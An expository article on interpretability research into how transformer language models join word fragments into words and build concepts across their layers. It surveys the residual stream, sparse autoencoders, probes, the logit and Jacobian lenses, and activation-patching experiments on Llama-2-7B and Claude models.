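# How language models build up a concept across their layers

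## Tokens, layers and the skip connection

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most current ones are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, often dozens of them, and make the prediction from the last layer's output. Along the way, the model turns fragments of spelling into something that behaves like a meaning. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, re-examines a common description of this process, in which early layers process syntax, middle layers begin to parse meaning and late layers integrate information over longer stretches of text. The idea has a precedent in image recognition. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found that the early layers of an image network detected edges while deeper layers responded to increasingly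 complex patterns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

It is harder than it seems to establish whether language models build up concepts in this orderly way. Much of the difficulty comes from the skip connection, which carries everything a layer receives past that layer unchanged.

### From text to vectors

Before the model runs, a separate program splits the text into tokens, each a whole word or a fragment of one. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples "Trend|ing", "n|app|ies" and "st|rag|glers", with bars marking the splits. None of the fragments of "stragglers" relates to people who fall behind, so if the model represents that meaning, it has to assemble the representation itself.

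For each token, the model looks up a vector, a fixed list of numbers called the token's embedding. The German article "die" and the English verb "die" have the same embedding if they are the same token. The model then keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position, and every layer adds to it. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

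A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network). Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, uses those weights to mix vectors computed from their states, and adds the result to the running vector. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them and projects the result back down. Attention could therefore bring information about "Trend" to the position of "ing", and an MLP could then respond to the pair, but it takes experiments to find out whether models do this.

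### The layer update

Write h(l) for the running vector at one position as it enters layer l. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, spell out the update for the usual modern design. Attention works on a normalised copy of h(l), rescaled to a standard size, and its output a(l) goes into the sum. The MLP then works on a normalised copy of the new sum, and its output m(l) goes in as well:

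h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

The h(l) on the right-hand side is the skip connection. In a classical network it would be missing and each layer would replace the representation it received, a contrast that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws. To see what the extra term does, start from the embedding, h(0) = e, and substitute each line into the next:

h(1) = e + a(0) + m(0)

h(2) = e + a(0) + m(0) + a(1) + m(1)

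h(l) = e + the sum of a(k) + m(k) over all layers k from 0 to l − 1

The state at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model normalises this sum once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, the unembedding. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities.

Successive states are therefore similar by construction. h(40) and h(41) share the embedding and the outputs of forty layers, and differ only by the output of one more. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) uses this difference to measure what changes at a given depth. The overlap also affects how to interpret refinement chains, in which researchers match similar features from layer to layer and treat them as successive versions of one concept. Some of the similarity between those features comes simply from the components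 the states share.

### Direct paths

Suppose that layer 30 begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W. Multiplication distributes over a sum, so

W h(30) = W e + W a(0) + W m(0) + … + W a(29) + W m(29)

One of these terms is W m(2). The MLP output of layer 2 reaches layer 30 by a direct path, meaning that no layer in between recomputes it. In the 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of the earlier layer by the input weights of the later one and call the product "virtual weights". Such weights exist for every pair of layers, however far apart. Normalisation complicates the algebra a little, because it divides the whole sum by a number that depends on all the terms, but the terms stay separate until the next nonlinear step.

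The longest direct path runs from the embedding to the output matrix. It carries no information from other positions, so it can supply only statistics about which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

None of this proves that a trained model uses any particular path. The virtual weights between two layers may be close to zero, or a layer in between may have cancelled the early output by writing its negative. There are hints that some neurons and attention heads do this, according to the 2021 framework. The running vector also grows as layers add their outputs, which dilutes each layer's contribution, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains. An early result can still be present at layer 60 but make up a very small part of the vector.

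Some recent models also depart from the plain sum. In a design called Attention Residuals, which *Depth Memory* (2026) credits to the Kimi team, each layer receives a weighted sum of earlier outputs, and the model computes the weights for each token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses a version of this design with outputs grouped into blocks. Early outputs still reach late layers in these models, but the strength of the connection varies, so the equation above no longer holds as written.

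### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A concept here is a meaning that people can name and test for, such as a word's sense or a property like toxicity. Inside the model, it corresponds to a feature, which is a direction in the space of activations (the numbers the model computes on a given input) that is active on a recognisable kind of input. Many neurons don't represent just one feature. In the 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues mention a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws.

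A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest possible case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number, h = f1 − f2. An h of 1 means that only the first feature is on, and −1 means that only the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because h is then 0, the same as when both are off. If each feature is on 5% of the time, independently, that happens on one input in 400, and a decoder with a simple nonlinearity recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder recovers only half, however rare the features are, so a poor score from a linear method doesn't show that a feature is absent.

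The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. An encoder multiplies an activation vector by a large matrix and, in the basic version, sets negative results to zero. This gives a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero: the sparse code c. Each entry in the code has its own decoder direction d, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active entries to approximate the original vector, with b as a constant offset:

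h ≈ b + c1·d1 + c2·d2 + …

Training favours a close approximation and few active entries. It uses no list of concepts, so people name each entry afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is active.

Those names are not fully reliable. Shi and colleagues report that an SAE can score well while splitting one feature of the network into several entries. SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values also score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. An SAE feature is therefore best treated as an estimate of something in the model. In addition, an SAE trained on one layer has no built-in link to an SAE trained on the next.

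### Examining a layer

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a concept from a layer's activations. Bogdan, for instance, ran short texts such as "A church and organ" through a model and fitted classifiers and regressions at each layer. If a probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about the concept in an accessible form, though the model may not use it.

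The logit lens is a method for interpreting a middle layer's state as though it were the final one. Researchers apply the final normalisation and the output matrix to that state to see which tokens the model would predict from it. This makes sense only because all layers add to the same vector, and it can miss information that later layers have yet to convert into the form the output matrix uses.

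In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of the model into another, at a chosen layer and position, and let the second run continue. If the output shifts towards the first run's output, the activation carried something that later layers use.

Ablation sets a component or feature to zero or to its average value and measures what gets worse. Setting a whole layer's contribution to zero in the update above gives h(l+1) = h(l). The damage can be hard to interpret, since later layers may fail because they lack the removed information or because their input is now unlike any they received in training.

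These methods support claims of different strength. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels, from a feature being statistically encoded in the activations to an explanation that predicts the model's behaviour under changes that weren't used to build it. Probes support claims near the bottom of this scale. Interventions such as ablation can support claims up to the fifth level, where changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed route.

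### The claim of 2022

The statement under test comes from Elhage, Hume and their colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company. They changed the nonlinear function in the MLP to make single neurons easier to interpret, then browsed through neurons in models of 16 to 64 layers. Many neurons in the early layers responded to the last token of a word split into several, such as the "ing" in "Trend|ing". Three separate neurons fired on "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none of them fired on the English word. The middle layers had more abstract neurons, including one that fired on numbers only when they counted people. A neuron in the last layer fired on "st" and raised the probability that the next token would be "rag", as in "stragglers".

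From this Elhage and colleagues sketched a rough layout. Early layers "de-tokenize", turning tokens into fairly concrete concepts such as words and phrases; the middle of the network deals in abstract concepts; late layers "re-tokenize", converting concepts back into tokens for output. (A later proposal by Lad and colleagues divides the stack into four stages.)

They rightly called all this very preliminary, because the examples were hand-picked and the models had an unusual MLP. In a separate blinded test, raters judged about 60% of neurons interpretable in most of the modified models, against about 35% in ordinary ones, but in the 64-layer model the figures were 42% and 33%. The authors later added a note that they had grown more pessimistic about the test, because the texts that activate a neuron most strongly reveal little about what its weaker activations mean. The same problem applies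 to the hand-picked neurons wherever their interpretation rests on strong activations.

The bigger gap is that locating word-like neurons in the early layers and abstract ones in the middle layers doesn't show that the model builds the abstract ones from the word-like ones.

### Three readings

At least three kinds of computation would produce that layout. In *stepwise building*, each layer makes something new from the previous layer's output. In *gradual amendment*, each layer slightly corrects a state that the skip connections carry forward mostly unchanged, so a concept is roughly in place in the early layers and becomes more precise in later ones. In *direct reuse*, later layers combine early results that reach them directly, and the layers in between contribute little.

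Versions of all three come from older work on image networks. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) contrasts the idea that every layer forms a new level of representation with its own proposal that a group of layers refines its estimates of the same features. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) expands the update equation into the routes a signal can take. The signal can go through or skip each layer, so a network of n layers contains 2^n routes from input to output.

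The effect of removing a middle layer should depend on how the layers work together. If each layer builds a wholly new representation from the last, the next layer gets input it cannot use, the damage carries through the later layers, and performance should fall close to chance. If each layer only amends the representation slightly, the model loses one small correction, so performance should drop only a little, and swapping two neighbouring layers should also do little harm. If later layers directly reuse the output of particular earlier layers, the loss should be large when they draw on the removed layer and very small when they draw on layers before it. Half of the routes through the model bypass the missing layer, so error should rise smoothly as more layers are removed.

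Veit and colleagues tested the effect of deleting layers from image classifiers. In a 15-layer network without skip connections, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer network with skip connections, most deletions made no noticeable difference, and removing 10 of its 54 blocks left the error at only around 0.2. The effect can also depend on a block's depth, since a single network can build a representation in its early blocks and refine it in later ones. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) found that in some image networks the first few blocks changed the state drastically and removing them made performance collapse, while most later blocks made small changes and the network could do without any one of them.

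In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted layers from language models and swapped adjacent ones. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, with the worst damage at the early and final layers. This counts against the strict version of stepwise building, at least in the middle of the stack, but is compatible with a milder one. Because of the skip connection, removing a layer takes away only what that layer would have added and whatever later layers would have made of it. Accuracy doesn't fall on prompts that don't require the missing concept, so average accuracy on ordinary text can hide the damage to prompts that do.

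A mild loss also doesn't distinguish gradual amendment from direct reuse, since it is compatible with both. A more selective test is to subtract an early layer's output from a late layer's input while keeping the outputs of the layers in between fixed. If the late layer's output changes, that layer was using the early result directly. If it changes only when the layers in between are also recomputed, the early layer affected it through them. Csordás and colleagues have used a version of this test on language models.

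## Reading hidden states: when a word or a name becomes recognisable

Joining fragments into a word is the easiest part of the 2022 layout to check, because researchers know in advance which word the model should form. They also know where to look. The last token of a word is the first with access to all the pieces, because attention never draws on later positions. Several groups have therefore taken the hidden state at the last token of a word or name and tried to decode the full word or name from it at each layer.

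### Whole words at the last token

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) first tested, without decoding any states, whether the state at the last token differs between real and invented words. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens among them, keeping each token in its usual kind of position, so that "ing" stayed at the end. They then gave the states from each layer of Llama-2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, to a simple classifier that labels a new example by its four nearest neighbours. In the first layers, the classifier did little better than guessing. Its accuracy climbed between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% in layer 13. On words of at least three tokens, its accuracy was only 61% when it used the state at the second-to-last token. A word's earlier tokens occur together just as often as they occur with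 the last one, so the familiarity of the sequence can't explain most of the 89%.

To find out which word the state represents, the researchers took words that the vocabulary holds as single tokens, such as "cats", so that each word had an embedding to compare the state with. They split each word into pieces, like "ca" and "ts", and ran these through the model after the 100 tokens that preceded the word in the original text. At each layer, they looked for the input embedding closest to the state at the last piece. This is a variant of the logit lens that uses the input matrix because the aim is to identify the current word, whereas the output matrix is tuned to the next one. From about layer 8, the nearest embedding was usually the original word's. The match rate peaked at over 80% around layer 15 and then fell, and 93.2% of the words matched in at least one layer. Typos made the task harder,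 but the state still matched the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases at the best layers.

A word like "unhappiness", which the vocabulary lacks, has no embedding to compare with. For these words Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a technique from Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) that gets a model to spell out one of its own states. It takes two runs:

1. The model processes the original text, and the researchers save the state at the word's last token from one layer.
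2. The model receives the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with the saved state in place of the input embedding for X, and generates a continuation.

Decoding succeeds if the model writes out every token of the original word. The success rate rose steeply around layer 3 or 4, reached 64% with states from layers 5 to 7, and declined after layer 7. The model decoded 77.4% of the words correctly from at least one layer. It may not combine the tokens of the other 22.6% into a single representation, or this prompt may just fail to elicit it.

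The saved state works in the second run even though it enters at the input, where the model has only ever received embeddings from its own vocabulary. It behaves like an embedding for a word that has none. Kaplan and colleagues converted such states into new vocabulary entries for Llama-2-7B, using a linear map and a short training run that adjusted only the new vectors. On Wikipedia text, the expanded model predicted the next token correctly 51.9% of the time, against 52.2% for the original. Accuracy fell to 47.3% when the new entries started from the average of the fragments' embeddings instead. On Arabic text, the entries made from saved states gave 53.2% accuracy, and those that started from averages gave 21.1%.

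### Gathering the pieces, then retrieving the word

Kaplan and colleagues also propose that attention first gathers a word's fragments at its last token and that the MLPs then retrieve a stored representation of the word.

The evidence that the model gathers a word's tokens together comes from attention weights. Across 5,571 two-token words, attention from the second token to the first was high in the first two or three layers, then fell by up to about 90%. There was also some early attention from single-token words to the token before them, but it had a lower peak, and in later layers it was higher than in the two-token words.

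To test retrieval, the researchers applied their embedding match to the MLP outputs alone, using the words with typos. The correct word appeared in the MLP outputs a few layers before it appeared in the running state. It appeared in at least one MLP output for 70% of the words (the paper's introduction gives 85%). The researchers call the store an inner lexicon and describe it as "soft" because a word's representation can combine several vectors and come from more than one layer.

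They then removed the MLP outputs in which they had found the whole word, which affected about 5% of layers, or one or two out of 32. The test words were split into pieces, such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing". The share of words they could identify in the running state fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little or no effect. This result is partly built into the method, because removing vectors that resemble a word makes the state resemble that word less.

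A second test avoids that problem by looking at what the model does with the word. With country names split in two, Llama-2-7B completed "The capital of [country] is" correctly 88% of the time. Removing outputs at random cut this to 74%, and removing the outputs that carried the country's name cut it to 41%. Later computation evidently depends on the retrieved word. The model still completed some prompts correctly, so either it has other ways of getting from the fragments to the country or the selection missed some relevant outputs.

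There is decent evidence that models build up representations of single words in steps, at least on a small scale. The pieces appear first, and a few layers later a component uses them to write something new.

### The fragments fade

The state at a word's last token may come to represent the whole word. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) tests whether that state still contains the tokens that make up the word. One of its examples is "northeastern", which Llama-2-7B receives as four tokens, "n|ort|he|astern".

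Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states at every layer of Llama-2-7B and of Llama-3-8B, a later model with a vocabulary four times as large. Given the state at one position, separate probes predicted the token at that position and each of the three tokens before it. Across ordinary text, accuracy for current and earlier tokens declined gradually with depth. But in 5,063 factual prompts that Llama-2-7B completed correctly, accuracy for both current and preceding tokens dropped sharply within the early layers at the last token of the subject, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars". The drop was weak or absent at the first and middle tokens of a name. The same drop occurred at the last tokens of about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia. When the subject was a single token, the probes could identify the token before it nearly 100% of the time.

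It is odd that a fragment becomes undetectable in a running vector to which layers can only add. Either a layer cancels the fragment, later outputs swamp it, or the information moves into a form that the probe doesn't fit. The last of these must account for some of the effect, because in the Patchscopes experiment the same model wrote out whole words, fragment by fragment, from states at layers 5 to 7. A vector that identifies "northeastern" is enough to recover the spelling if the rest of the network has learned how to spell it. The reported erasure is therefore a loss of linear readability, and the information can survive in the identity of the word.

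Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for any sequence of tokens. Write δ(t, i) for the drop in the probability that a probe at position t gives to the correct token i places away, measured from layer 1 to layer 9. For a sequence of n tokens, the score is

ψ = [δ(last, 0) + the sum of ±δ(t, i) over all n positions, for i = −1 and −2] / (1 + 2n)

The sign is plus if the lost token belongs to the sequence and minus if it comes before the sequence starts. For example, if the probability of each of the three tokens in "Cal|g|ary" drops by 0.8 at "ary" and nothing changes elsewhere, the full word scores 2.4/7, or about 0.34. The partial sequence "g|ary" scores only 0.8/5 = 0.16, because the drop for "Cal" is subtracted. To build a list of vocabulary items, the researchers scored every possible sequence in a document, repeatedly took the highest-scoring one that didn't overlap with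 those already chosen, and averaged the scores of sequences that appeared more than once.

From 500 Wikipedia articles, the method produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B, including "North Dakota", "Mediterranean" and "intermittently", but also fragments like "enn State". Of these sequences, 44.9% were multi-token words or named entities (the precision). Recall was 1.6% for each of the two types, so the method missed nearly all the multi-token words and names in the text. For Llama-3-8B, precision fell to 5% and recall to 0.1% or less. The paper notes that this model's larger vocabulary already covers many words, and that its list leans towards longer expressions such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income".

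Some of the misses may be units that the model does treat as wholes, and nobody has a correct list to check against. Rare words also count against recall, even though the method leaves out anything that appears only once. Still, comparing layer 1 with layer 5, 13, 17 or 21 instead of layer 9 reduced recall to 0.2–0.3% and hardly changed precision. The average effect at the ends of words is convincing, but the method's list is too incomplete and too sensitive to the choice of layer to serve as an inventory of a model's words.

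### Phrases and named entities

In the 2023 paper *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained probes on MLP neurons to distinguish particular sequences of tokens, and found what they called compound-word neurons. Feucht and colleagues give "apple developer", "Bloom|ington" and "research|gate" as examples of expressions that activate such neurons in Pythia, a family of research models. Each of these neurons responds to several unrelated expressions, so its activity alone doesn't identify the phrase. This fits Kaplan's soft lexicon better than the idea that each phrase has its own neuron.

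*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, by Geva, Bastings and colleagues, describes a stage of subject enrichment, in which the early layers collect information about an entity at the last token of its name. Meng and colleagues had reported in 2022 that facts about the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, were concentrated at "le", the final token of its name. This more or less follows from the architecture, because at "Space" the model can't yet add information about Seattle when the text might continue with "Station" or "Jam". Feucht and colleagues note exceptions, such as "The E|iff", after which a model may already have enough information to identify the Eiffel Tower.

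Enrichment is a different operation from joining. No regrouping of the fragments of "Space Needle" would produce Seattle, so the model has to add it from what it learned in training. This is the first point at which the hidden state holds something worth calling a concept, beyond the identity of a word. Later results fit the proposed location of enrichment, since information about the fragments fades in the early layers at the last token of a name. But Feucht's probes only predicted nearby tokens, so they provide no evidence that the entity's attributes replace that information.

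More direct confirmation that words and names share some machinery comes from Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, who analysed the first attention layer of GPT-2 without running the model at all. In that layer, each state is a token embedding e plus a vector for its position, so the attention score between positions i and j multiplies out into separate terms. One of them,

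e(i) W e(j), divided by a normalising factor,

depends on position only through that factor, and otherwise just on which two tokens are involved (W is a product of the head's weights). The researchers could therefore compute, for any token, which earlier token a given head favours. For "tarian", the top choice in one head was "Liber". Another head favoured "sap" for "iens", as in "sapiens", and "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" for "Jackson". That second head, at least, handles fragments of words and parts of names alike.

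This head was also the best of the twelve at favouring tokens that belong together, averaging 0.88 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Two others scored around 0.8, while four scored below 0.5. Two further terms, which depend only on position, increase attention to nearby tokens. The gathering step requires both preferences, and the analysis found them without choosing any test sentences. However, the analysis covers only one layer of an old model and doesn't cover the retrieval by the MLPs.

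### Which layers hold contents the model can put into words

All these experiments look for a word or name that is present in the text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for anything the model might be disposed to say, whether or not the text mentions it. They worked at Anthropic, mostly with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. (The title refers to global workspace theory, an account in neuroscience of which information in the brain is consciously accessible. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.)

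Their tool, the Jacobian lens, refines the logit lens by correcting for changes in format between a middle layer and the last. Make a small change to the state h at layer l, and the final-layer states at that position and later ones will change too. For small changes the relationship is linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues averaged these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J(l) per layer. The readout is then

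lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J(l) h))

where U is the output matrix and softmax turns scores into probabilities. With J(l) set to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, this becomes the logit lens. The averaging is there to remove whatever a state does only in one particular context, so that the remainder reflects a general tendency to make the model say a word.

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, they show concepts relevant to the task, and the same concept often remains the top result across neighbouring tokens. In the last few layers, they show the model's prediction for the next token instead.

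The middle range also contains concepts not named in the prompt. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in intermediate layers. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction and left the rest of the state unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept also took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. In Claude Opus 4.5, given ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the readout first. The next one, 42, followed about eight percentage points of depth later, and 49 came in the final layers. All three numbers had been rising in the ranking together before that, so the steps overlap, but they follow the order the calculation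 requires.

These depths don't fully match the earlier findings. Whole words were decodable in Llama-2-7B at layers 5 to 7, or 16–22% of the way through, but the lens finds little at that depth in Sonnet 4.5. The two results come from different models and even less similar tools. The lens can name only concepts that are single tokens in the vocabulary, so it has no entry for a word like "unhappiness" that the model has just joined from several tokens. The paper leaves open whether the early layers lack expressible content or hold it in a form the lens cannot read.

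One experiment suggests that the way a model represents a name does change at around 38% of its depth. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues mixed the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions, put the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and measured, without the lens, how close the resulting state was to the state for each unmixed name. In early layers, the state followed the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% depth onwards, it sat close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed. With an unmixed name, though, the lens could already pick up the country after a few layers. Early layers therefore already carry some meaning, and the boundary may have more to do with settling on an interpretation than with meaning first appearing.

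Follow-up work hasn't resolved the question about the early layers. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) applied the lens to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text, and found a broad division between early and late layers. The division was visible even with the lens fitted on a single prompt, and became clearer with more prompts. So it isn't peculiar to Claude, and it doesn't result from the amount of data used to fit the lens. But the evidence still comes from the same lens, and two theoretical papers indicate what that lens is likely to miss. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026), it detects "coherent" features more readily than others. These are roughly the features along which a small change grows in a consistent way as processing continues. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) derives the lens's readout as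 an approximate expectation over the model's future outputs. If either account is right, the lens could easily miss an early feature that helps to assemble a word without pushing the output in a consistent direction.

### Readable information and used information

The clearest demonstration that a readable concept may go unused comes from the same Anthropic experiments. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight prose passages, each in a recognisable language that the text never named. For a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. They then exchanged the Spanish direction for the French one. Asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model had answered García Márquez and now answered Victor Hugo. Asked to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish. The information that the lens displayed was the same in both tasks, but only one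 of them relied on it in that form. (How models represent one concept across several languages is a subject of its own.)

A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show, so an empty readout is weak evidence that the information is absent. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks the lines in about the right place, so it must be tracking their length somehow. Yet no number showed up in the lens during this task, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The part of the state that the lens can express as a small set of words never accounted for more than 10% of the state's variance.

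A decoder can also supply part of the answer itself. The tuned lens is similar to the logit lens but adds a trained correction for each layer. On a question whose answer is the colour of Mars, it showed "red" from 38% depth onwards, at layers where the Jacobian lens still showed "color" and "Mars", because it had learned to guess the output. In the first third of the model, nearly all its advantage over the logit lens came from an offset that is the same for every input, so its readings there depended little on the state it was supposed to decode.

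Patchscopes has a subtler version of this problem. The saved state enters at the bottom of the model, and the second run then processes it with all 32 layers. If attention has gathered the fragments at the last token but the MLPs haven't yet retrieved the word, the MLPs can retrieve it during the second run. The prompt also identifies X as a word, which makes a correct guess from partial information more likely. Guessing from the final fragment alone can't explain the whole result, because the earliest states hold little else, yet success only rises steeply around layer 3 or 4. But at those layers, the model may well have gathered the fragments without yet combining them.

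Kaplan's comparison with embeddings involves no second run, and in it the original word became the usual match only from about layer 8. The two experiments used different words, and a state can represent a word without resembling its embedding, so the gap between layer 4 and layer 8 doesn't measure how much Patchscopes contributes. Still, decoding a word at layer 5 doesn't show that the model had assembled it by then. To test that, researchers have to change a fragment's activations at a chosen layer of the original run and check whether the word still forms.

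## Swapping activations: how word pieces are joined into a word

Busigin and Pinter (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, mostly on Llama-2-7B. They applied activation patching to pairs of words that share a token and measured how far the patched run moved towards the other word. For words of two tokens, they traced most of the joining to layer 1, which is earlier than the decoding experiments suggested. (The numbering probably starts from zero, which would make this the second layer.)

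### Canonicity

The test words are English words that the vocabulary holds as single tokens. Busigin and Pinter split them artificially, so each word has a reference to compare with: the state that the model computes when it receives the word whole. They call the similarity between the two states canonicity:

canonicity = (h_split · h_whole) / (|h_split| |h_whole|)

The similarity between the two states is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. Both states come from the last position in layer 30 of 32. The researchers chose that layer because similarity there tracked the model's behaviour best. This relationship weakens in the final layer, as the model turns the state into a prediction.

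The choice of split makes a large difference to what the model predicts next. "sh|own" has a canonicity of 0.96, and the model continues it much as it continues "shown". "show|n" has a canonicity of only 0.29, and its most likely continuation is "ights", so the model evidently treats the "n" as the start of "nights" instead of the end of "shown". Across the two-token splits, the fifth with the highest canonicity led to the same top prediction as the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

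### Pairs that share a piece

Each pair has one split that works and one that fails, and their canonicity differs by at least 0.30. There are 12,663 two-token pairs for Llama-2-7B. In some pairs the words share their last piece, as in "po|or" and "err|or", and in the others they share their first piece, as in "fo|lder" and "fo|od". The model receives the pieces without any surrounding text.

With "po|or" and "err|or", the last position starts from the same embedding in both runs. Any later difference there must come from the first position, and only attention can carry it. With "fo|lder" and "fo|od", the first position has identical states in both runs at every layer, because attention never draws on later tokens. Attention should therefore deliver nearly the same information to the last position, and the runs differ mainly in the token already there. The two words should then diverge in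 the MLP.

When two words share a first token, their layer 1 attention outputs are nearly but not exactly the same, because the second token also affects how much attention goes to the first. Busigin and Pinter measured a cosine similarity of 0.948 between the outputs for such pairs, against 0.739 for words with different first tokens.

In the main experiment, they patched one component's output at the last position from the working run into the failing one. They then compared the patched run with the whole-word state of the working split. If the activation comes from "po|or", for example, the measure is how close "err|or" gets to "poor". They report the result as a share of the gap:

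gap closed = (patched − failing) / (working − failing)

When the pairs shared the last piece, the average similarity was 0.44 in the failing runs and 0.91 in the working ones. Patching the layer 1 attention output raised the failing runs to 0.69, which closes 0.25/0.47, or 53%, of the gap. When the pairs shared the first piece, the same patch closed 1%, and it was the layer 1 MLP output that closed 52%. (The 53% and the 52% come from different sets of pairs, so they don't add up to a whole.)

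The attention patch also raised agreement with the whole word's top prediction from 3.5% to 27.6%, while patching in an activation from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9%. The MLP patch raised agreement from 1.9% to 26.8%.

The attention result is more secure than the MLP result, because the pairs leave no other route for the information. The MLP result has a second possible explanation. The second pieces of "fo|lder" and "fo|od" differ, so an MLP that processed only the second piece would also produce an output that favours one word over the other. Timing supports the view that the MLP combines the two pieces. In all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter later tested, the MLP output mattered most in or just after the layers where attention was collecting the first piece.

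Most of the attention signal passes through three of the layer's heads (24, 27 and 28), and head 27 alone closes 17% of the gap. To test whether these heads simply copy the previous token in any text, Busigin and Pinter repeated the patch on 1,000 sequences of two whole words, such as "the cat" and "a cat". The patch closed 6.2% of the gap for these sequences, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. Layer 1 attention also moves information between whole words, but that information has much less influence on the later state.

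This experiment comes closest, of the evidence so far, to showing that the model builds a word's representation step by step. One component delivers a piece, the next uses it, and the word's later representation depends on both. But the experiment doesn't show how the layer 1 result reaches layer 30. The result could travel by the direct path, or the layers in between could rework it, and patching measures both effects together.

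### Longer words

Splitting a word into more tokens delays the joining by only a few layers. Busigin and Pinter built pairs of longer words that differ only in the first token, such as "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion", and patched the whole state at the last position, one layer at a time. For two-token words, the patch closed 80% of the gap by layer 2. Three-token words took about three more layers, and each further token added less than one. Six-token words reached 80% by layer 6, which is still within the first fifth of the network.

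A piece further from the end of the word takes more layers to have its effect, so the number of tokens isn't the only factor. In three-token words, the patch closed 80% of the gap by layer 3 when only the middle piece differed, and by layer 5 when the first piece differed.

One reason for this is that some of the information travels in stages. "ic" and "ipa" are the same tokens in both words, so their states can differ only through what they have picked up from "ant" or "part". The researchers took a working run and replaced the states at these middle positions with those from the failing run. Canonicity fell, so the middle positions were passing on information about the first piece. Each position mattered for only two or three layers, and this period started about one layer later for each step along the word.

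Replacing all the middle positions at once reduced canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. These drops are larger than they seem, because even the failing two-token runs kept about half the similarity of the working ones. In five-token words, the joint drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each position separately, so the relays partly compensate for one another. Ablation studies have the same problem with layers, since removing one component understates its role when another can compensate.

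### Twelve models and two speeds

Busigin and Pinter repeated the tests on twelve models from eight families, with 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. In every model, attention first transmitted the piece and an MLP then produced output specific to the word. The depth at which this happened varied widely with how each model represents token order.

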